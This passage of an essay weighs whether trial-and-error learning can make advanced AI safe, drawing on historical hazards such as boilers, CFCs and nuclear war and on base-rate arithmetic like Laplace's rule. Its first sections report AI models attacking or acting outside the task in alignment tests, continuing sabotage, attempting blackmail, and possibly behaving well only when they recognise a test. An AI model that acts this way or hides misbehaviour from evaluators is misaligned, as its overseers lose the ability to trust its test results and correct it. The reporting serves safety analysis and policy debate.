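| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task | Frequently |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task | Frequently |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task | Frequently |
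| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Frequently |

Later Claude models improved on Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the new challenges, while the newer models raised it much more often.

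A rough calculation suggests that both explanations could be partly right. If a new model never misbehaved when it recognised a test, but otherwise behaved as badly as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise about 98 per cent of tests to score 1 per cent instead of 60. A model that recognised only 90 per cent of tests, and behaved well in all of those, would get the same score by misbehaving in 10 per cent of the rest. Its true rate of misbehaviour would be much lower than Mythos 5's, but still ten times the measured rate.

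Mythos 5.1 rarely attacked in the new challenges, but in the replays it often continued an attack already under way. GPT-5.5 scored zero in the new challenges, mainly because of practical obstacles, but it also continued attacking in the replays. These results are another reason for caution, because a score of zero can mean that a model was unable to misbehave in a particular test, or that it started from a point where it was less likely to.

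Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats everything around it as fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of the new challenges that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Its score of 32 per cent is therefore hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of the replays for the same reason. However, Mythos 5 had described a real target as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation.

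Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. Souly's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026) described a set of scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Another AISI study tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. Claude Opus 4.7 never did, while Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time. UK AISI urged caution about the results because models were increasingly recognising tests. Realistic scenarios are the most direct answer, but testers may have to keep improving them as models get better at telling them from real use.

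With AI, the first of the five conditions may fail without anyone realising. Developers could stop seeing a fault that is still there, because they have only trained the model to detect the situations in which they test for it.

### How much time a delay buys

AI's capabilities keep growing while developers correct earlier models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

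On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make the finished model harder to steal, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

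Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose part of its lead, but the benefit to everyone else may be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. On that estimate, Anthropic is giving up 14 to 21 days of pretraining for each day gained, mainly because its other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the 2-to-3-day estimate is slightly too low.

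The waiting period could do more if companies kept using it. The table gives the group's very uncertain median estimates for two milestones. Amodei suggested that governments might require the longer wait.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
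| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A short wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows how quickly each one can help build the next. It also provides a regular period to test each model before it contributes to its successor. But two weeks is a short time to find a fault. Anthropic took about six months to put its better remedy for blackmail into a model, from the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to that of Opus 4.5 in November. AISI took nearly three months to publish its analysis of Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had built successors.

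Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for the later stages of their training. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders cannot easily check this, which is a weakness of any voluntary delay.

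### Who can insist on a correction

OpenAI corrected GPT-4o quickly because it wanted to and because the old version was still available. Before the release, nobody could make OpenAI listen to the testers who thought something was wrong. The chief engineer who distrusted the boiler at the Brockton shoe factory was in a similar position to those testers.

After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI improved its security and monitoring and stopped allowing internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests. These changes protect the public during its tests, but only a model's developer can retrain the model.

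Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

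American steamboat inspections had little effect until the law of 1852 specified a test and barred boats that failed it from carrying passengers. Outside auditors will likewise be most useful if they can test the most capable models themselves, including those a company uses only internally, and if a bad result has consequences.

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that Congress go further and require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun to work with such evaluators. Amodei would also let the government block a new model's training, internal use, or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports these measures but expects disputes about what counts as unacceptable, because methods for assessing the risks are still immature.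 Nobody can measure whether an advanced AI is safe as clearly as inspectors in 1852 could measure the pressure a boiler withstood.

### The case for gradual release and the critics' answer

OpenAI and other developers favour releasing a series of slightly better models and correcting each one as problems appear. They argue that no set of tests will catch every problem. OpenAI drew that lesson from GPT-4o, and added that real-world use helps it spot problems and learn what matters to users. For instance, it had not fully appreciated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Gradual release also means that people encounter each fault while models are still fairly weak. Kutasov and colleagues judged in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic.

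Gradual release may also help catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because ordinary use may reveal its misbehaviour while the harm is still limited. This would not work if, as Yudkowsky fears, the model misbehaves only when it has a good chance of getting away with much greater harm.

Amodei adds that careful companies can improve the whole industry, because competitors copy good safety methods and practices. He opposes stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

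Lifland says the developers do not have enough time for this. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

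The failures of 2026 support part of his case. The incidents involving Claude and Mythos 5 happened during tests, and one involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Releasing models to the public gradually cannot prevent failures that happen before release. If the most dangerous model is the one a company is using to build the next one, the safeguards have to work inside the company first.

The incidents also support the developers' position. They did no known lasting harm, they led Anthropic and AISI to change how they search for failures and run tests, and both organisations published enough for others to learn from. A complete pause would have prevented the incidents but also the lessons. Wildavsky made the same objection to "trial without error". Lifland's proposal comes close to that rule, because he wants nobody to build an AI that could cause human extinction until people know how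 to do it safely. But Lifland would apply the rule only to systems whose failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it, and Wildavsky's defence of trial and error assumed that people would survive their errors.

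## Whether hazards that allowed correction belong in the base rate

AI developers have corrected many faults, but the fear about advanced AI is that it could fail in a way nobody could correct. Anyone estimating that danger from the history of other technologies has to decide whether to count hazards that gave people many chances to learn. The table scores the hazards discussed so far on the five conditions for trial-and-error learning. A question mark shows a doubtful score, explained in the last column. A dash means nobody would be left to meet the condition.

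| Hazard | Failure noticed | Survivable | Cause found | Lesson carries over | Fix imposed in time | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | They still kill about 40,000 Americans a year |
| Pesticides | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | DDT's harm took 25 years to establish; insects became resistant; the farm lobby resisted limits |
| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Higher pressures made old experience misleading; factory owners escaped regulation for decades |
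| Airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | The Comet and the 737 MAX had unfamiliar faults |
| CFCs | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Scientists found the ozone hole 55 years after sales began; there is only one ozone layer |
| Power reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Severe accidents came from rare combinations of faults; Soviet designers left a known flaw in place |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The scores refer to tests on weakened organisms; nobody knows how much harm stronger ones could have done |
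| Mirror life | Yes? | No? | Yes? | No? | No? | Nobody has made a mirror organism, so every score is a prediction |
| Accidents with nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | An accidental nuclear explosion could have started a war; safer designs spread slowly |
| Large nuclear war | Yes | No? | Yes? | No? | No? | Survivors might lack the records and institutions to learn from it; each false alarm so far had a new cause; nobody can impose a fix on nuclear powers |
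| Igniting the atmosphere | – | No | – | – | – | None |
| Mars spacecraft | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | An agency can try again, but not with the lost spacecraft; the cause may be only probable; the next one may fail differently |
| AI systems so far | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Some failures went unnoticed for months; evidence about causes is indirect; fixes may not hold in new kinds of work; only the developer can retrain a model |
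| Advanced AI | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | People disagree about whether a failure would be final and how much weaker systems can teach |

The scores depend on whose survival is in question. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky notes that the loss of Mars Observer was final for the scientists who had staked part of their careers on it, but not for humanity. He also warns against assuming that a project can be repeated because its parts can. A new company can redesign its running shoe many times, but it usually gets only one chance to survive. Similarly, correcting hundreds of small faults in AI models does not show that people could recover from losing control of a powerful one.

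If survivability means that humanity would survive, most of the hazards clearly meet the criterion. Only mirror life, nuclear war and the ignition of the atmosphere fail it, and nobody has made mirror life. That leaves two hazards with any record, which is very little to base an estimate on.

### Laplace's rule for a list of hazards

Suppose a historian lists 20 hazards that people feared might cause a global catastrophe, and none did. Dividing zero catastrophes by 20 hazards gives a risk of zero, which is far too confident after so few cases. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave 1.2 per cent a year for nuclear war, avoids this by calculating

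(failures + 1) / (cases + 2).

For the 20 hazards this gives 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent for the next one.

The rule first treats every possible risk between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. If the true risk is *r*, the chance of seeing *n* cases without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so a long clean record makes high values of *r* much less likely. Averaging all the possible risks, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives exactly 1/(*n* + 2). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that this calculation requires independent trials with the same probability. Twenty technologies as different as pesticides and hydrogen bombs plainly do not have the same probability of causing a catastrophe.

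Laplace knew that his rule ignored knowledge of how things work. In his own example, he supposed that the sun had risen on each of 1,826,213 days of recorded history, so the rule gave a chance of about one in 1.8 million that it would fail to rise the next day. Critics found this absurd, but *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes Laplace's remark that confidence would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons. Knowing how something works can also make it look more dangerous than its record does, as with a bomb that has sat in a warehouse for 20 years without exploding.

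A single estimate does not show how little a short list can establish, so it helps to calculate a 95 per cent upper bound too, as with nuclear war. For 20 hazards, that bound is 14 per cent. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a simple formula for it. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of cases, works only for samples of more than about 30, and for two cases it would give an impossible 150 per cent.

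*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to technologies. Biologists deliberately searched for harm from recombinant DNA, whereas farmers used DDT for years before anyone could show the harm it was doing. A hazard can look like a success in such a list only because its damage has not appeared yet.

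### Leaving out the hazards that allowed correction

Suppose that 18 of the 20 hazards allowed people to correct their mistakes and 2 did not. Someone who thinks advanced AI belongs with the 2 might leave out the other 18. Laplace's rule then gives 1/4, or 25 per cent, and the upper bound rises to 78 per cent. A compromise is to count each of the 18 as a fraction of a case, such as a quarter. They then add up to 4.5 cases, so the total is 6.5 and the estimate is 1/8.5, about 12 per cent.

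The next table also gives the result under the alternative that adds half a case of each kind, known as the Jeffreys prior.

| How the 18 correctable hazards count | Total cases | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 14% |
| At half weight | 11 | 7.7% | 4.2% | 24% |
| At quarter weight | 6.5 | 12% | 6.7% | 37% |
| Not at all | 2 | 25% | 17% | 78% |
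| No cases of either kind | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Laplace's rule gives 50 per cent when there is no evidence, as the last row shows, so removing evidence raises the estimate towards 50 per cent. Leaving out the 18 hazards takes away a reason for thinking AI safe but adds no evidence that AI is dangerous. The resulting 25 per cent comes largely from the starting assumption.

The exclusion would change the estimate much less for someone who began with a stronger opinion. If other evidence had already convinced them that the risk was low, as strongly as 98 clean cases would, their estimate would be 1/120 with all 20 hazards and 1/102 with only 2, both close to 1 per cent. The jump from 4.5 to 25 per cent therefore depends on starting with a weaker opinion, and neither side should treat it as a discovery.

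How people count cases can matter as much as which ones they exclude. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for past inventions that might reasonably have seemed capable of causing human extinction. None had caused it, and he applied the Jeffreys prior to estimate the chance that the next one would do so within 50 years. He got 5 per cent when he grouped similar inventions together and 0.6 per cent when he counted them separately, an eightfold difference. Those figures correspond to nine groups and about 81 inventions. He considered this kind of estimate too high either way, because it ignores everything else people know about how hard humanity is to wipe out.

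Quarter weight is no less arbitrary. How much a hazard counts should depend on why it did not cause a catastrophe. Boilers could never have threatened humanity, however badly people managed them, so their record provides almost no evidence about whether people can prevent global disasters. CFCs could have done enormous damage if production had kept growing, so stopping them in time is evidence that people can. Suppose 5 of the 18 correctable hazards were like CFCs and the other 13 were like boilers. Counting the 5 in full with the 2 that allowed no correction makes seven cases, and Laplace's rule gives 1/9, about 11 per cent.

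That result is close to the one from quarter weighting, but the reasoning is easier to check. Strict exclusion also has a drawback. If only hazards that allowed no correction count, a historian has to leave out CFCs, even though people noticed that worldwide danger and acted before it became unmanageable. Recombinant DNA would also be excluded, although biologists made errors survivable before they began to learn from them.

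### Counting the first serious failure instead

All these estimates count a hazard as a success if it never caused a global catastrophe. Someone worried about a first critical try might ask instead whether people had the hazard under control before its first serious failure. Boilers, airliners and reactors would all count as failures by that test, because people made them much safer only after explosions, crashes and meltdowns.

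If all 18 correctable hazards in the hypothetical list also failed seriously before they were controlled, and the other 2 have not failed, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a serious failure before control at (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86 per cent. The optimist's 4.5 per cent comes from the same history but estimates the chance of a global catastrophe.

Recoding makes the result depend heavily on what counts as serious. Freitas-Groff cites a study of new medicines approved in the United States between 2001 and 2010, which found that 1.35 per cent were withdrawn over safety problems but 32 per cent had some safety event after they reached the market. He also estimates that manufacturers recall 58.5 per cent of car models within 50 years of production, but only 8 per cent for a defect that could kill. The failure rate for car models would therefore range from 58.5 per cent if every recall counted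 as a failure to zero if only global catastrophes did.

A serious AI failure would be irretrievable only if it prevented people from trying again. The chance that the first serious failure happens and is final equals the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it is final if it happens. If the chance that it happens is 86 per cent, the combined chance is 0.86 times the chance that it is final.

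| Chance that a first serious failure would be final | Chance that a final failure happens first |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 77% |

LeCun would choose a row near the top and Yudkowsky one near the bottom. The history of boilers and aircraft is of some use for the 86 per cent, but not for choosing a row. The true total could also be higher than the one in the table, because people might survive a first failure of AI and die in a later one.

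The 86 per cent figure may be too pessimistic, because AI developers who believed that one failure could be final might prepare much more carefully than boilermakers did. But competition could stop them, and the record of products sold before they were safe is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about institutions. Aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed better standards and regulators, which shows that improvement is possible, but not that safeguards will be good enough, or ready in time, in a particular case. Someone can accept all of this optimistic history and still think that AI's first serious failure will come before adequate rules.

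### Whether the criterion assumes what it should prove

LeCun and OpenAI expect people to correct AI step by step, so they would reject the argument that boilers and aircraft should be left out of the base rate because AI allows no correction. If critics exclude every correctable hazard because they believe AI is not correctable, the higher estimate they get only restates that belief as a number.

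This is a good objection to simply excluding the correctable hazards, but people can instead give a probability that AI is one of them and use it to weight the estimates from the two groups. In the hypothetical list, the 18 correctable hazards alone give an estimate of 1/20, or 5 per cent, and the 2 others give 25 per cent. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI allows correction should then estimate 7 per cent, someone 50 per cent sure should estimate 15 per cent, and someone 10 per cent sure should estimate 23 per cent.

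The calculation is too simple because it treats correctability as all or nothing. On Marks's view, people could correct many faults and still face a few critical tries. Still, two people who agree about the history of technologies such as steamboats can use the calculation to see that their disagreement is about AI.

Some sceptics suspect that people call AI different whenever a precedent is reassuring. If somebody says that people have controlled dangerous forces before, the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable than any of those forces. If somebody points to a bottleneck, such as the supply of computer chips, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. No evidence about existing systems can refute such arguments, which may help explain why well-informed people give estimates as far apart as 1 and 50 per cent.

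The suspicion is reasonable when somebody adopts the criterion only after seeing which cases it removes, but it has less force when the same conditions apply to every hazard. The five conditions separate mirror life from recombinant DNA, and none of them is specific to AI. They also limit the evidence available to pessimists, who cannot exclude boilers as evidence that people will control AI and then cite the boiler explosion on the *Sultana* as evidence that people will fail.

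The conditions also make the claim about AI partly testable. Researchers can measure how often a fix for one model works on the next, how long faults go unnoticed, and whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use. Even a pessimist should give correctable hazards more weight if lessons carry over reliably through several generations of AI, and an optimist should give them less if fixes keep failing whenever models begin a new kind of work. Survivability is the exception. No experiment on a weak system can show directly that people would survive the failure of a much stronger one, so both sides rely more on argument than on evidence there.

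### Knowledge and control instead of time

Perhaps the amount of time matters less than what people can do with it. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson argues that controlling a risk takes enough knowledge to choose a remedy and enough political, legal and practical power to apply it. He sorts past risks by how well each requirement was met, and finds that societies have managed some types well but not others.

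| Type of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed fairly well** | | | |
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Strong | Variable, but improves as the activity grows | Most ordinary pollution |
| Precaution built into equipment and routines | Weak | Strong | Reactors, airliners |
| Possible extreme risks from scientific research | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
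| **Managed with difficulty** | | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Weak at first | Weak, because industries already depend on the activity | CFCs, acid rain |
| Harm that depends mainly on how people use a technology | Weak | Weak | Smartphones and road safety |
| Loosely defined technology | Very weak | Very weak | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence |

The table does not include calendar time. Parson argues that a new technology's risks may still be familiar, because a new factory's smoke follows the same chemistry as an old one's. Regulators may therefore need little experience with the factory itself. Conversely, an unsuspected harm can be hard to deal with even when the substance causing it has been used for decades.

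Factory boilers and the Comet support his view, because boilers allowed more time for correction than the Comet did, yet had the worse outcome.

Time is still worth having because people use it to gain knowledge and build institutions, but both are hard to do if the first failure is final. Parson's two requirements do not cover that possibility. He does warn that when societies let pollution grow and then catch up with it, as they often do, this counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Survivability therefore has to be a separate condition, as it is among the five.

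Parson's third well-managed type includes two worries about global disaster that scientists examined and then set aside. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, and physicists later ran new particle accelerators that a few experts had feared might destroy the Earth. Neither led to disaster. Parson tentatively counts both as successes, but he adds that if the experts had no good way to assess the danger, going ahead may have been a lucky gamble. A base rate does not distinguish a careful decision from a lucky one, because both count as cases without a catastrophe.

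Parson placed AI among the loosely defined technologies. Rules are hard to write for a term that covers everything from credit scoring to autonomous agents. But the fear of an irretrievable failure concerns a narrower group of systems, and only a few companies can currently build the most capable ones. Governments might be able to control those systems as tightly as they control airliners if they chose to. Knowledge of the systems would remain weak, because engineers understand a jet engine much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

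### What a list of successes leaves out

Optimists' lists tend to include the car, the aeroplane and other technologies that people now feel comfortable with. This choice is partly circular, because technologies too dangerous to keep, such as the hydrogen airship, fall out of use and are forgotten. Others are still in use and still harmful after decades of feedback, but they seldom appear as examples of learning.

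Parson's article gives several examples of hazards that people have struggled to correct despite having time to learn about them. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century and had good evidence of its importance two or three decades before governments took it up. Fishing crews can see each year's catch, yet Parson cites an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that people will systematically overfish. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure leads officials to respond to that uncertainty by allowing a bigger catch. Firearms are a third example, since people know very well what causes the harm but have trouble agreeing on a remedy.

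Adding correctable hazards that people failed to control can change the base rate a great deal. If a list contains 18 correctable hazards and people eventually controlled every one, Laplace's rule gives a 5 per cent chance that they would fail to control the next. If the list had omitted 6 hazards that stayed uncontrolled despite decades of feedback, adding them would raise the estimate to (6 + 1)/(24 + 2), or 27 per cent.

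But including the same 6 cases would slightly lower the estimated risk of global catastrophe, since none of them has caused one. Optimists could fairly say that people often live with an uncontrolled hazard for a long time. Leaving these cases out matters most to anyone who believes that AI will become safe because enough experience always leads to control, since overfishing remains uncontrolled despite plenty of experience with it.

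### Whether any reference class is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would reject most of these numbers. They accept that no reference class is perfect, but they think the problem becomes much worse as cases become less alike. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it compares. Forecasters had more trouble with Greece's possible exit from the euro, because they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Human extinction through AI is even less like any past event. They argue that nobody can use past accidents or the Industrial Revolution to predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

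They allow an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often much larger ones should happen, including sizes that nobody has seen. Small AI failures would be equally useful if researchers had a comparable theory relating them to large ones. So far nobody has one, and many arguments about trial and error in AI are disagreements about what that theory would predict.

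Expert judgement does not solve the problem for them. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A good track record on other questions would not show whom to believe, because someone could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one without the flaw.

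Their criticism of precise estimates is persuasive. But they also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because such policies are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to also help if the risk is high.

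The same problem affects Narayanan and Kapoor's later comparison of AI with electricity and the internet. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can differ in kind from earlier ones even if it spreads gradually and people see it coming. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they draw qualitative lessons from history, not probabilities. But their choice of electricity as the model still affects which policies look sensible, so they need to defend it as much as they would a probability estimate.

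Another reader of their essay raised a difficulty that applies to every base rate for technology. An asteroid's path does not depend on what people do, so astronomers can estimate the danger first and consider defences afterwards. Aviation's safety record, however, already reflects the work of investigators, pilots and regulators, so relaxing those efforts because the record is good would remove one of the reasons it is good.

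### How Steinhardt and Freitas-Groff chose their cases

Two attempts to find a base rate for catastrophe show how much the result depends on the starting point. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt started with disasters and looked for their causes, while Freitas-Groff started with things that advanced AI might resemble and asked how often they had ended in disaster.

Steinhardt, an AI researcher, searched lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters for events that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within ten years. He found 11 since 1500, which implies a chance of about 2 per cent a year. Events that killed 10 per cent were about a tenth as common, which implies a 5 per cent chance of such an event within 25 years. All 11 were epidemics, wars or famines, and he found no technology that had directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. He concluded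 that the newness of AI was no reason to expect it to cause one.

He then looked for features that the causes of past disasters had in common, including disasters that affected other species. Some causes were huge natural events. Others were organisms that could copy themselves and adapt, or groups of people who coordinated to take land and power. AI can copy itself, may adapt quickly and could coordinate in large numbers, so he put it closer to a new disease or an invading army than to a new machine. He added 10 percentage points for AI to the 5 per cent base rate, a personal judgement that the historical count does not directly support.

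His animal evidence is relevant to whether having time to adapt matters. About a third of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and human hunting was probably an important cause. Losses were smallest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people and their ancestors for hundreds of thousands of years. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, most of the mammal species disappeared. Natural selection is a kind of trial and error, and the animals that had more time for it did better. The comparison with AI is loose because people, unlike these animals, can plan, but these species are among the few cases in which a lack of time to adapt may have led to extinction.

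Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to a similar reference class, the arrival of species much more capable than those around them. His estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI vary enormously between classes.

| Reference class used by Freitas-Groff | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species and their effect on other species | 0–67% | 6.7% |
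| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from existing AI systems, extrapolated | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, bioterrorism and other proposed causes of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within the first class, the estimate depends heavily on which group of species humans are compared with. According to one of his sources, about half of all large animal species died out after people arrived. He knew of no extinctions caused by the other great apes, so he divided that figure by eight to represent a typical great ape species and got 6 per cent. Dividing it by 450 for all primates gave 0.1 per cent.

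The high upper figure for product defects comes from counting recalled cars as failures, even though manufacturers use recalls to correct defects. Freitas-Groff included it because some people think any serious defect in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic. As in the calculation that gave 86 per cent, he used the same history as the optimists but classified the outcomes differently. He considered product defects a poor guide and gave them little weight.

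Combining Freitas-Groff's reference classes in different ways gave probabilities of human extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call such exercises "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing comparisons that favour its view. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander produced a base rate of about 100 per cent by counting the times a more intelligent human species had replaced its predecessor. He offered it as a reason to distrust the method. Freitas-Groff thinks the method can still be informative, because it shows which comparison somebody has to rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a modest benefit, but it helps to locate the disagreement.

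Neither Freitas-Groff nor Steinhardt sorted cases by whether people could correct their mistakes. If they had, Freitas-Groff's product defects and many of Steinhardt's famines would have counted as correctable, but asteroids too large to deflect would not. Steinhardt found nine major famines in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second, probably because people had become better at growing and storing food.

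### A rule for reporting base rates

A historian can avoid much of this confusion by writing down the outcome and the conditions for correction before choosing any cases. The outcome might be a global catastrophe, a serious failure before the hazard is controlled, or failure to control it within fifty years. The historian should also state which of the five conditions a hazard must meet to count as correctable, and who must be able to survive its failures. The list of cases should include hazards that remain uncontrolled, and the historian should report the result with and without the correctable cases.

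For the hypothetical 20 hazards, the report would look like this.

| Outcome | All 20 hazards | Only the 2 that allowed no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 4.5% | 25% |
| Serious failure before people had control | 86% | 25% |

Excluding the correctable hazards raises the first estimate and lowers the second, so a historian could get a preferred answer by choosing which cell to report. Showing both rows and both columns lets readers see that choice. It also lets them see that the right-hand column is based on two cases and that its 25 per cent comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption.

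Some decisions are the same whichever column is used. Testing a powerful model before giving it more freedom, for example, is worth some expense whether the risk of catastrophe is 4.5 or 25 per cent. Where the choice of column would change the decision, the useful evidence would come from AI itself rather than from more research on boilers. It would be especially useful to know whether faults in weaker systems give reliable warning of faults in stronger ones.
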